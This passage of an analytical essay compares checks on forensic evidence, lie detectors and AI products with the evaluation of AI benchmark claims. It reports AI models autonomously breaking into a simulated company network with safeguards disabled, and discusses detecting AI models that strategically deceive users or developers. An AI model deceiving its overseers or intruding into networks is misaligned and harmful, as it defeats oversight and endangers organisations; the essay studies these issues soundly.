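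Courts have more often limited what firearms examiners may say than excluded their testimony. This seems a reasonable response to a report that found firearms analysis promising but insufficiently tested. But such limits are weaker than they look if jurors take "consistent with" to mean a match, as they may have at Steven Avery's trial. Bitemark evidence has fared worse. In 2020 Mississippi's supreme court held that a bitemark cannot reliably identify an individual and threw out the murder conviction of Eddie Lee Howard, who had first gone to death row in 1994.

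NIST's 2023 review of bitemark comparison, also unfavourable, is one of the agency's scientific foundation reviews. For each review, NIST staff collect the published studies on a forensic method, consult outside experts and report what the data support, but don't advise courts on whether to admit the evidence. Some reviews have been favourable, such as one in 2022 which found that the examination of computers and phones has a firm foundation in computer science. A 2021 draft on DNA mixtures concluded that there was too little public data for outsiders to judge how reliably laboratories interpret them, including when they use software such as TrueAllele. Laboratories had run many validation studies but often had not made the detailed results public.

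These reviews are slow, and a laboratory can ignore them. But a judge with no scientific training can now read an independent summary instead of relying on the experts the parties hired.

### AI output without an expert witness

Rule 702 applies to expert witnesses, but a police officer might run a face recognition search and tell the jury what came up without knowing how the software works. If the officer testifies as an ordinary witness, it is unclear whether the prosecution has to show that the software is reliable.

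In May 2025 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) proposed a new Rule 707 to close the gap. "Machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert would have to meet the standards of Rule 702 if the same conclusion would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The public comment period ran from August 2025 to February 2026. Of the 59 written comments, only three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

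The most common complaint about proposed Rule 707 was that "machine-generated" covered too much. WLF (2026), a free-market legal foundation in Washington, pointed out that a computer printout is literally machine-generated. The American Association for Justice, the trial lawyers' association that wrote *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence* (2026), also thought the rule too broad, the law firm Proskauer reports. Others feared that the rule would encourage lawyers to replace experts with software, which nobody can cross-examine.

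The Justice Department told the committee that the problem had not yet appeared in court and that judges could already demand an expert. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender, replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She said that software that only copies a phone's contents may need no expert, but an AI tool that searches the copy for patterns or relationships is doing an expert's work. Nobody seems to have counted the cases. A shortage of court rulings is weak evidence that they are rare, because there is no Rule 702 ruling when evidence escapes scrutiny under that rule.

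The committee's revised draft meets several of the objections. It covers "artificial intelligence" instead of all machines, requires advance notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain to the judge how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional cases the judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The draft's explanatory note suggests what a judge should consider:

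- whether the training data represent the population in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- what records it keeps, and whether others can reproduce the output
- whether independent evaluators have tested it and can get access to it
- whether the other side has learned as much as it would from a human expert

Cybercheck would have done badly on nearly all of these. The note also sensibly says that a judge should usually reject output from a system nobody can explain, unless the side offering it has studies that show a low error rate. PCAST reasoned similarly about human examiners, whose judgement is equally hard to inspect.

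Rule 707 would probably not have kept Cybercheck out of the Akron trials. Cybercheck's founder testified in person, so the defence could already have challenged the evidence under the ordinary rules for expert testimony. Federal rules also do not bind state courts, although many states copy them.

The committee decided in May 2026 not to move ahead with the rule, and the body above it sent the rule back for more study in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that no version could take effect for more than three years. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from a civil defence lawyers' group, said that a symposium planned for October was to consider whether the rule was needed. In November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward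 mothballing" the project, which also includes a draft rule on deepfakes.

### How scientists repaired DNA typing

The 1989 New York case, *People v. Castro*, concerned the murder of a woman and her two-year-old daughter in the Bronx. The company Lifecodes tested a bloodstain on the watch of José Castro, a neighbourhood handyman, and reported that the blood matched the woman's DNA. Lifecodes put the odds of a coincidence at about 1 in 189 million.

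Castro's lawyers found scientists willing to examine the raw data from the laboratory, Lifecodes. The data showed that Lifecodes had not consistently followed its own rule for declaring a match. Several experts from both sides then met without the lawyers, which was unusual, and agreed in a joint statement that the data were not good enough to support the company's conclusion. After a hearing of about 12 weeks, the judge accepted that DNA typing could work in principle. He allowed the tests showing that the blood was not Castro's, but excluded the match with the victim.

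Castro later pleaded guilty and admitted that the blood was the victim's. The match was correct, but the judge was still right to exclude it, because nobody could have known it was correct from the way Lifecodes did the test.

Fixing forensic DNA testing took most of the following decade. The FBI and other laboratories wrote common guidelines, and the National Research Council published reviews in 1992 and 1996. Some DNA variants are more common in particular ethnic groups, and scientists argued fiercely about how to account for this when calculating the odds of a coincidental match. They largely settled the question by collecting more data. In 1994 Congress required the FBI to set quality standards, and required regular proficiency tests for examiners whose laboratories contribute to the national DNA database. Eric Lander, a geneticist who testified for Castro's defence, later co-chaired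 PCAST when it wrote its report on forensic science.

DNA typing had advantages that hair and bitemark comparison lacked. It came from a large field of research whose scientists did not depend on police laboratories for work. It also produced measurements that others could check, and researchers could count how common each variant was. When the judge excluded the DNA evidence, laboratories had a clear way to improve it, whereas bitemark examiners would have had little to improve after a similar ruling.

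### Reopening old cases

The FBI hair review found overstatements in more than 90% of the trial transcripts it checked, but it came too late to prevent any of the harm. Defendants and prosecutors could still learn from it that an expert had exaggerated. In federal cases, the Justice Department also agreed not to use time limits to block appeals, and the FBI offered new DNA tests where a judge or prosecutor asked for them.

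The review could not overturn convictions or waive the time limits in state courts, and it came too late for defendants who had already been executed. It did not cover testimony by the hundreds of state and local examiners the FBI had trained. It also depended on DNA testing becoming good enough to expose errors in hair comparison, and DNA tests were possible only if somebody had kept the hair.

Even an expert's retraction may not be enough to overturn a conviction. At William Richards's trial in California in 1997, a dentist linked a mark on his murdered wife's hand to his teeth. The dentist later withdrew the opinion, but in 2012 the state's supreme court upheld the conviction by four votes to three, reasoning that an expert's change of mind did not make the original testimony "false evidence". California's legislature changed the definition of that term in 2014, and the same court overturned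 the conviction in 2016. Texas had passed a law in 2013 that lets prisoners challenge convictions based on discredited science. Without such laws, a court can accept that a method was worthless and still uphold a conviction that relied on it.

### Bans that exempt the government

Before 1988, American employers gave an estimated two million polygraph tests a year, mostly to job applicants and staff in private companies. The Employee Polygraph Protection Act (1988) stopped most of this by barring private employers from requiring or even suggesting a lie detector test, including voice stress analysers and similar devices. Employers who break the law face fines, and the people they tested can sue them.

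The Act is easy to apply because it does not require anyone to prove that a test is valid. A shop manager does not have to understand error rates, and an applicant does not have to hire an expert. Congress had reason to doubt the tests, because in 1983 its Office of Technology Assessment had found very little evidence for using polygraphs to screen staff.

One of the law's exceptions fits that evidence fairly well. An employer investigating a specific theft may ask an employee it reasonably suspects to take a polygraph, but may not dismiss the employee on the result alone. The exemption for federal, state and local government fits the evidence badly, because it left polygraphs legal for security screening, the use the National Research Council later found hardest to defend. Congress presumably accepted the errors for the sake of national security.

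The ban also led many employers to turn to written honesty tests, which the Act does not cover. In 1990 the Office of Technology Assessment found too little good research on these tests to say whether they worked. Newer tools may fall under older laws, however. In 2024 a federal judge let a job applicant sue the pharmacy chain CVS under a Massachusetts ban on lie detectors, over an AI video interview that allegedly assessed his honesty.

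Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act (2024) has banned AI systems that infer emotions from faces, voices or other biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble gives low validity as one reason for the ban: such systems have limited reliability, their signals are not specific to particular emotions, and results from one setting may not hold in another.

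Police and border authorities may still use AI "polygraphs or similar tools", which the Act classes as high-risk. Developers will have to test these tools, document how they work, state their accuracy in the instructions and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027, following a European Commission proposal in November 2025.

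The duties would require the developer of a system like iBorderCtrl to document more than the public ever saw about iBorderCtrl. But the Act sets no minimum accuracy, and for these uses the developer certifies its own compliance without an outside body. The entries for police and border tools are also in a part of the EU's database that the public cannot read. A developer who sincerely believed a result based on 18 people might still be able to sell the system.

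### Consumer law and AI accuracy claims

The US Federal Trade Commission requires advertisers to have evidence for a claim when they make it, so the agency does not have to prove that a product is useless. This approach suits AI tools well because the seller usually knows far more about them than anyone else.

Workado advertised 98% accuracy for a text detector that caught only 53% of AI-written passages outside academic writing. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) describes an order that requires the company to keep its evidence for any accuracy claim and publish a description of that evidence on its website within a day of making the claim. The order generally lasts 20 years, and each violation could cost up to $53,088, according to the FTC. The order does not make Workado pay anything for the original claim.

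In the Evolv case, the company also told customers that a "fully independent third party", a sports security centre, had validated its weapons scanners. According to the complaint, as summarised in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024), Evolv had helped design the experiment, worked with the centre to remove negative findings from the report, and sponsored lunches at the centre's conferences. A careful buyer who asked for outside validation would have received that report.

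The FTC alleged that Evolv had advertised its scanners as able to detect all weapons, ignore harmless items and cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors. In two places where the scanners were used, most of the alarms were false. In a 2024 trial on the New York subway, EFF, a digital rights group, counted 118 false alarms in 2,749 scans. The scanners found 12 knives and no guns, so roughly one alarm in 11 was correct. In the schools of Dorchester County, Maryland, the scanners raised 33,515 alarms in 145,460 scans over seven months, and staff confirmed 123 weapons. About 23% of scans led to a false alarm, and there was one confirmed weapon for every 272 alarms. The county's figures come from Hunterbrook Media, whose affiliated fund held Evolv shares at the time, although the figures are unfavourable to the company.

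Weapons are rare, so even a good scanner can have a low share of correct alarms. Neither set of figures shows sensitivity, the share of weapons detected, and only a test with planted weapons could.

Evolv reported that only five of the 65 customers that could cancel their contracts under the settlement did so. This does not show that the scanners work as advertised, since the option excluded schools that had run a trial of at least 30 days or bought 15 or more scanners, and cancelling would have left a school looking for a replacement. But keeping the scanners was not necessarily a mistake. One school security director told Hunterbrook that before relying on them, he had asked law enforcement officers to walk through with "every weapon imaginable". Some districts also reported sharp falls in weapons incidents after installing the scanners, though they had no comparison group.

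The FTC cannot always get refunds for customers misled by AI claims. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the part of the law the agency used against Evolv allows orders about present and future conduct, but not refunds for past conduct. Ferguson thought that even letting schools out of their contracts was "on the very edge of its authority", and another commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, dissented from that part. The FTC has obtained payments in other cases. In August 2026 it finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay a total of $930,000 for allegedly misrepresenting an "Active Listening" AI marketing service (FTC, 2026).

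The agency can also act against an organisation that uses a bad tool. In 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition for surveillance for five years. It alleged that Rite Aid's system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters thousands of times and that the company had not tested the system's accuracy before using it. The agency normally could not act against a police force that did the same.

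### What the successes have in common

| Check | What sets it off | Evidence required | Power | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frye, Daubert and Rule 702 | Usually an objection at trial | General acceptance, or a reliable method reliably applied | Exclude or limit testimony | Most polygraph results out; hair and bitemarks in for decades |
| Proposed Rule 707 | AI output offered without an expert | As for Rule 702, normally explained by an expert | Exclude the output | Not in force and close to being shelved |
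| DNA repair | A successful challenge in 1989 | Tested procedures, population data, proficiency tests | Exclusion from court; conditions for database access | A valid method for single-source samples |
| NIST reviews | NIST selects a method | Published studies | None | Bitemarks unsupported; firearms review unfinished |
| FBI hair review | Three exonerations | Agreed limits on what a hair match can show | Notify the parties; waive federal time limits | Widespread errors exposed, limited remedies |
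| Employee Polygraph Protection Act | An employer proposes a test | None for banned uses | Fines and lawsuits | Most private testing ended; government testing continued |
| EU AI Act | Use at work or school; sale to police or border agencies | None for banned uses; otherwise the developer's own documentation | Fines and removal from the market | Too early to judge |
| FTC | Misleading advertising or harmful use | Support for a claim when the seller makes it | Binding orders, sometimes payments | Claims restricted; most eligible Evolv customers stayed |

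The clearest successes are the repair of DNA typing and the end of most private polygraph testing. In both cases, believing in the tool was no longer enough to justify using it. Prosecutors lost evidence when a laboratory's work was poor, and employers who used the polygraph risked a lawsuit. The FTC's orders work similarly on a smaller scale. NIST's reviews and PCAST's report were scientifically stronger than most court hearings, but a laboratory that ignored them lost nothing unless a judge chose to act on them.

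Access to the data also mattered for DNA evidence. The experts in Castro could see the laboratory's raw results, whereas Cybercheck's opponents had almost nothing to examine. The polygraph law worked without such access because it did not depend on anyone evaluating a test, so not every successful check requires it. But access is probably essential for improving a tool or deciding which uses of it to allow.

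Timing also seems important, though less decisive. A ban or an exclusion can prevent harm, while the hair review could only look for it afterwards. But Daubert hearings also come before the verdict, and judges in those hearings still admitted hair comparison.

Eight checks are too few to prove any of this, especially as they dealt with different tools. DNA typing may have succeeded mainly because the underlying science was good, in which case the same demands would only have ended bitemark comparison sooner. The polygraph is a better comparison because the tool stayed much the same while the rules differed. After 1988, private employers largely stopped screening staff with it while federal agencies continued, even though both had access to the same research. That suggests the rules mattered, but agencies guarding nuclear secrets also had stronger reasons than shops to keep a doubtful test.

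There is even less evidence about the downsides of these checks. Nobody has counted the sound results that judges have excluded, as in Castro's case, or the useful products that sellers held back because they could not afford testing.

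## What an AI test score does and does not show

A general AI model can write software, answer medical questions and solve physics problems. Nobody can test it on everything people might use it for, so developers report its scores on benchmarks. Readers treat a score as evidence of a skill, and the skill as evidence of how the model will perform in real work. Both inferences depend on assumptions that the score alone cannot justify.

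| Inference | Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| From the reported score to performance on the test | The answer key is right, and there were enough questions and runs | A correct answer counts as wrong |
| From performance on the test to a skill | The questions represent the skill, and nothing else decides the result | The model has memorised the answers, or loses marks over formatting |
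| From the skill to performance in use | Conditions of use resemble those of the test | Users give vaguer instructions than the test does |

Suppose a model scores 95% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems. If the answer key is correct, the model can solve most of those problems. The benchmark is meant to measure "multi-step mathematical reasoning", but crediting the model with that skill assumes that it did not simply repeat answers from its training data. Trusting it with a firm's accounts also assumes that real accounts are as tidy as school problems.

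### What benchmarks measure

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well the makers of language-model benchmarks had supported such inferences. The review started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search and AI screening cut these to 522. A team of 29 experts then kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a fixed set of questions about each.

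Most of the papers (78%) defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, including that of "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and 53% offered evidence of construct validity.

More than a quarter of the benchmarks included questions chosen because they were readily available. One popular source is AIME, a mathematics exam that uses easy numbers because students sit it without calculators. A perfect score would not show that a model can handle awkward numbers. Other flaws can make a model look worse than it is. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a particular format, and a model can produce the right answer in the wrong format.

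The percentages are approximate. When pairs of experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The review also stops at 2024, so it predates most of the tests developers now use to compare their best models. A benchmark may measure a skill well even if its makers never showed that it does.

Newer work tries to measure construct validity instead of arguing about it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) starts from two old ideas in psychology. If several benchmarks all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should do well on the others (convergent validity). The scores should also agree less closely with scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity). In the simplest statistical model of this kind, each score has two parts:

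Score = (weight × underlying capability) + error specific to that benchmark

Nobody observes a capability directly, so researchers estimate it from how scores on different tests correlate across many models. These correlations are better evidence of what a benchmark measures than its name is, but they do not show what the shared capability is. Newer models tend to do better at almost everything, so mathematics and law scores could be closely correlated just because both rise with general progress.

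The name of a benchmark can mislead even when the scores are accurate. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis on GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026. The model scored 37.6% on one benchmark's "alignment" tasks, four times the previous best. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, where it asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. This behavior is good, but alignment usually means something much broader, that a model pursues the aims its developers and users intend. Mowshowitz thinks the same model "seems pretty misaligned", which could be true even if the benchmark score is accurate.

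### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. Players have to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. The test counts how many actions they need. Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* reported in spring 2026 that no model from the biggest laboratories had scored even 1%. By November GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to figures from the test's maker that Mowshowitz quotes.

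The setups differ in how much the model can remember. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an analysis of the model's predecessor by ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, explains that the standard setup gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model has to decide which notes to keep as it plays. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed.

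ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on both setups at six levels of reasoning effort. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup and from 96.7% to 99.9% on the adapted one. The adapted runs also cost less at every level, so more computing does not explain their higher scores. It seems that the model could solve the puzzles but lost points on the standard setup mostly because it had trouble continuing from its own notes.

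The 100% therefore supports the claim that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve these games when it has its developer's memory features, and it is the more useful figure for a customer whose software also has those features. The 70.3% shows how the model performs with little more than its own notes, and it is better for comparing models from different companies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for the earlier model, announced a score of 99.9% in its opening lines without naming the setup. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the role of the harness, which is the software around a model. ARC Prize describes this harness as adding memory, not hints about the games.

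An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8% with the standard setup, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) blamed the setup. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that official scores leave out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. OpenAI had an interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize later found the same pattern in its own runs with GPT-6 Astra and now publishes both scores.

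ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by those who completed it. The baseline excludes people who gave up on the level, so an average player would do worse. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels.

These results do not show that the model is as capable as a person at everything. ARC Prize notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and it does not claim that Astra has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus, a long-standing critic of such claims, called the system impressive but said the key question was how robust its abilities were. Mowshowitz reports that most feedback on GPT-6.2 Astra was negative, because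 the model solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants. A puzzle with a fixed goal would not reveal that weakness. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) also mentions users' complaints. But online complaints do not reliably measure how common the problem is, since satisfied users have less reason to post.

### Breaking into a simulated network

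The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test of whether AI models can take over a company's computer network without human help. Zero Energy is the hardest simulated network the institute has built. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest attempt took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

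The conditions of the test affect what follows from this result, and not all in the same direction.

| Condition | Effect on the inference |
|---|---|
| Strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in | Strengthens it, because the models had to find weaknesses that the testers had not prepared |
| Twelve runs on one network | Good evidence of consistent success on this network, little evidence about others |
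| The model's safeguards switched off | Shows what the model can do, not what a member of the public could get it to do |
| No security team watching | Leaves open whether defenders would have noticed and stopped the attack |
| A setup error that gave the model a head start | Makes success from an ordinary starting point less certain |
| A simulated company | Real networks could be harder or easier |

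If the runs were independent, 12 successes in 12 attempts make it very likely that the model's true success rate on this network is above 78%. But results from one network are weak evidence about performance on others, just as 12 comparisons of the same two bullets would be weak evidence in court about firearms examiners in general. The head start is a smaller problem, because if GPT-5.6 Sol had it too, the error alone cannot explain why the newer models succeeded.

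The lack of defenders matters more for some organisations than for others. In 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA had human attackers use the same methods on two organisations at the same time. According to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026), staff at one took the affected machines off the network within 2 to 20 minutes, while nobody at the other responded. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) identifies the organisation that responded as a water facility. Starks writes that the facility stopped the attackers from going further, but IntelFusions reports that they took over the Windows domain, the central system for managing users and computers, at both organisations.

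A test without defenders therefore models the second organisation reasonably well but the first poorly. The second also still used default passwords on one of its web applications, so Zero Energy may have been harder than some real targets.

The finding that ability rose sharply is also supported by FrontierCyber, a test in which models try to find unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But neither model solved any challenges in the top category, "elite". GPT-6 Astra also did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, which suggests that the difficulty labels, or the percentages, are rough.

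These results support the claim that the models can break into at least one well-secured network by themselves. As Thesis9 points out, they do not show that anyone with the public version could break into a real company. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. That was sensible because organisations can take precautions against an ability they know exists, and proof from real victims would come too late to help them.

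### An answer key with mistakes

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. The researchers converted the answers to numbers that a model could not easily guess. GPT-6 Astra, with web access and the ability to run code, got 49 right for an average of under $3 each.

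The score was lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of the model's answers wrong. When they consulted the physicists who had set the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions. After the physicists corrected these, all of the model's disputed answers turned out to be right. If, for example, five such errors had stayed in the answer key, the model would have scored 88%, and readers would have blamed it for the physicists' mistakes.

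Correcting a key in this way risks bias, because an expert who knows the model's answer may be influenced by it, much as fingerprint examiners changed the features they had marked after seeing a suspect's print. It is safest for the expert to redo the calculation without seeing that answer. Even without this precaution, the corrected score is probably close to the truth, because a wrong calculation is unlikely to produce exactly the number that a model reached by a different method.

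The model's one remaining failure may also be partly due to the question itself. The task, which no model solved, was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and the researchers concede that the solution involved "some play on the terms".

The researchers ran each test only once, and a score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a true success rate of about 90% on problems like these. Without web access, GPT-6 Astra got 46 right, which suggests that it had memorised much of the physics literature. Memorisation is less of a flaw here than in most benchmarks because the answers were unpublished, and remembering the relevant formulas also makes a physicist better at physics. However, some experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems, so the researchers could not rule out that some answers had leaked.

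The score supports a claim about calculation, which is only part of research. Chandra and colleagues describe their problems as "turn-the-crank" work, in which a physicist extends a known result with known techniques. Someone first has to choose a good question and turn it into a calculation. The researchers thought AI agents still lacked taste in choosing problems, but they based this on their own experience and conversations and could not quantify it.

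A second physics benchmark, *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), gives lower scores. Five models solved between 49% and 68% of problems that asked them to derive published results, and between 19% and 74% when they had to work out the consequences of changed assumptions without outside tools. PHYRD also marks the parts of a solution, which revealed conceptual errors and missing arguments. TheoPhysEval marks only the final number, so a model could reach it by a flawed argument and still get full marks. The scores may differ because the benchmarks measure different things or because they tested different models.

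### Testing detectors of AI deception

Researchers who want to detect deception by AI models often have no answer key to test a detector against. A good detector could reveal that a model was strategically misleading its users or developers, even if nothing in the model's behaviour showed it. To measure the detector's sensitivity and false positive rate, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such examples do not yet exist and that there are concrete obstacles to collecting them. All three work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit from a working detector.

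A false answer is not enough to show deception, because the model may have made a mistake. Researchers can instruct a model to lie, so that they know which answers are lies. But following an instruction to say something false may differ internally from deceiving someone unprompted, much as committing a mock crime in an experiment may differ from committing a real one. If researchers wait for unprompted cases instead, they have to infer why the model gave the false answer. Smith and colleagues consider several proposed workarounds valuable but insufficient on their own.

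Polygraph field studies have a similar problem, and confessions after failed tests make it worse. A detector of AI deception could seem more accurate than it is in the same way. If developers mainly investigate conversations that the detector flags, they will confirm many of the deceptions it caught and few of those it missed.

Testing an AI model for lying is only partly like giving a suspect a polygraph. AI researchers can run the same model thousands of times, change one detail of the situation and record the model's internal activity, none of which a polygraph examiner can do with a suspect. But researchers usually have less useful outside evidence. DNA or camera footage can sometimes show who committed a crime, whatever the suspect was thinking, while outside evidence about a model's answer usually shows only that the answer was false, not that the model was lying. A detector with unknown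 error rates might still help developers decide which conversations to read first. If it flagged nothing, that would be poor evidence that the model is honest, just as passing a polygraph was poor evidence that an employee was loyal.

### How far the forensic comparison holds

The main objection to comparing AI with forensic tools is that hair examiners used the same basic method for decades, while AI models improve within months. People who dismissed bold claims about AI have also often been wrong. *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reported that models left most research-level problems unsolved and were "still of limited use for researchers". Twenty months later, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems in TheoPhysEval, though these were different problems. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) suggested that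 the limitations of language models left them "perhaps of limited practical utility", a doubt that now looks mistaken.

Professional AI evaluators have underestimated AI too. ARC Prize expected AI to keep needing more actions than people to solve unfamiliar games. The AI Security Institute reported that the best model in its tests had completed an easier, weakly defended network in only 3 of 10 attempts, and within months two models were beating Zero Energy every time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's estimates of how quickly AI is becoming able to complete longer cybersecurity tasks, measured by how long they take a human expert. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months. Newer models then exceeded those projections.

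The objection is strongest where people can check what an AI system produces. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize. A badly designed benchmark of mathematical reasoning is no reason to doubt a proof that passes a computer check. Testers can also see whether an attack on a network succeeded. Jurors never had this kind of direct evidence for a hair match, because they could not see whose head the hair came from.

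Rapid progress in AI should make people more willing to believe a new claim, much as a higher base rate makes a positive test more credible. But a general record of success cannot replace a test of whether a particular product works for a particular use. Nobody seems to have counted how many bold claims about AI came true and how many failed, and successes are easier to remember. Thais recalls that Elon Musk called self-driving "almost...a solved problem" in 2015, and that Nvidia's chief executive said in 2017 that it was possible "right now".

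Better models also cannot recover information that is not in the data. No software could have determined from Emmanuel Mervilus's polygraph chart how much of his reaction was grief for his mother. The comparison with forensics holds best for tools that judge honesty, intentions or character from ambiguous signals and whose users rarely learn the right answer.

DNA typing is a closer parallel to general AI models than hair comparison is, because its basic science was sound and it improved quickly, but laboratories oversold it at first. An AI developer's claim can likewise be correct before the developer has the evidence to convince others, as the laboratory's was in the Castro case.

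AI test results can go out of date quickly because AI progresses quickly. A 1974 study of hair comparison still had some bearing on the method 25 years later, but GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy would have been a poor guide to GPT-6 Astra, which came out within months. Anyone claiming that AI can or cannot do something should therefore specify the date, model and setup. A new version also may not improve in every respect. GPT-6.2 Astra outscored its predecessor on both ARC-AGI-3 setups, but many of its users were still unhappy with how it followed their requests.

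## Reporting AI evaluations and checking them independently

A reader needs more than the date, model and setup to judge a capability claim. In most of the failures in lie detection, forensics and policing, a seller, examiner or agency left out something it knew or could have found out. A test report should cover at least ten things, each of which was missing in a past case where it would have exposed a weak claim.

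| What to report | Case in which it was missing |
|---|---|
| Task | Workado's detector measured writing style, but the company sold it as a test of authorship |
| Version and setup | OpenAI announced 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 without saying at the top that the setup used its own memory features |
| Conditions and population | Workado advertised a figure for research abstracts as if it covered all text |
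| Sample size and uncertainty | iBorderCtrl's accuracy of about 75% came from 18 people at most |
| Types of error and their costs | Evolv promised to detect all weapons, but in two places most of its scanners' alarms were false |
| Comparison group | Voice stress programs classified 83–87% of answers correctly in a jail where calling every answer true would have scored about 90% |
| Ground truth | Epic identified sepsis partly from what doctors had already noticed |
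| Failed runs and missing results | Cybercheck's founder admitted one error in 2,900 searches, while an Ohio agency got no results for many of its cases |
| Who tested and who paid | Evolv allegedly helped design and edit a "fully independent" test of its scanners |
| Uses the test does not support | Police treated face recognition leads as grounds for arrest |

A dishonest or careless seller could still fill in every row. Cybercheck's founder gave a sample size and an error count, but nobody could check how the company knew where the suspects had really been. Each answer therefore needs enough detail for an outsider to question it. For example, readers can't judge "expert labels" as ground truth unless the report also gives who the experts were, what they could see and how often they disagreed.

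### A bare claim rewritten

Suppose a company tells insurers that its software "detects fraud with 95% accuracy". A full version of the claim might read like this, with invented numbers throughout:

> Version 3.2 of our software flags motor insurance claims for investigation. In March 2026 a university laboratory tested it once on 10,000 claims from two British insurers that had supplied no data for its development. Investigators who could not see the software's results examined every claim and found that 200 were fraudulent. They could not reach a verdict on another 300 claims, which we left out. The software flagged 120 of the 200 fraudulent claims (60%, margin of error 53% to 67%) and 420 of the 9,800 honest ones (4.3%, margin of error 3.9% to 4.7%). Of the claims it flagged, 22% were fraudulent. It could not read 60 claims, which we counted as not flagged. The insurers' existing rules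 flagged 90 of the fraudulent claims and 490 of the honest ones. Each flag takes an investigator about three hours and delays payment by an average of nine days. We paid the laboratory, which fixed the threshold in advance and was free to publish any result. The test does not support refusing a claim without an investigation, or using the software for other kinds of insurance.

The original 95% figure was accurate, because the software correctly classified 120 fraudulent claims and 9,380 honest ones. But software that never flagged anything would have been right 98% of the time. The full version also shows that nearly four in five of the customers the software flags are honest.

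In one respect, the accuracy figure alone understated the software's benefit. The claimed accuracy was only one percentage point above the 94% achieved by the insurers' existing rules, but the software caught a third more of the fraud with 70 fewer false alarms.

A buyer can also adapt the full capability claim to its own business. If only 1 in 200 of the claims it receives is fraudulent, and the error rates stay the same, about one flag in 15 will be correct. The buyer should also ask about the 300 undecided claims, because they outnumber the proven frauds. If all 300 were frauds that the software missed, its sensitivity would be 24%, not 60%.

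An advertisement has no room for all this, but it could state that the software caught 60% of the fraudulent claims in a test and that about one in five of the claims it flagged were fraudulent, and tell readers where to find the rest.

### Existing standards

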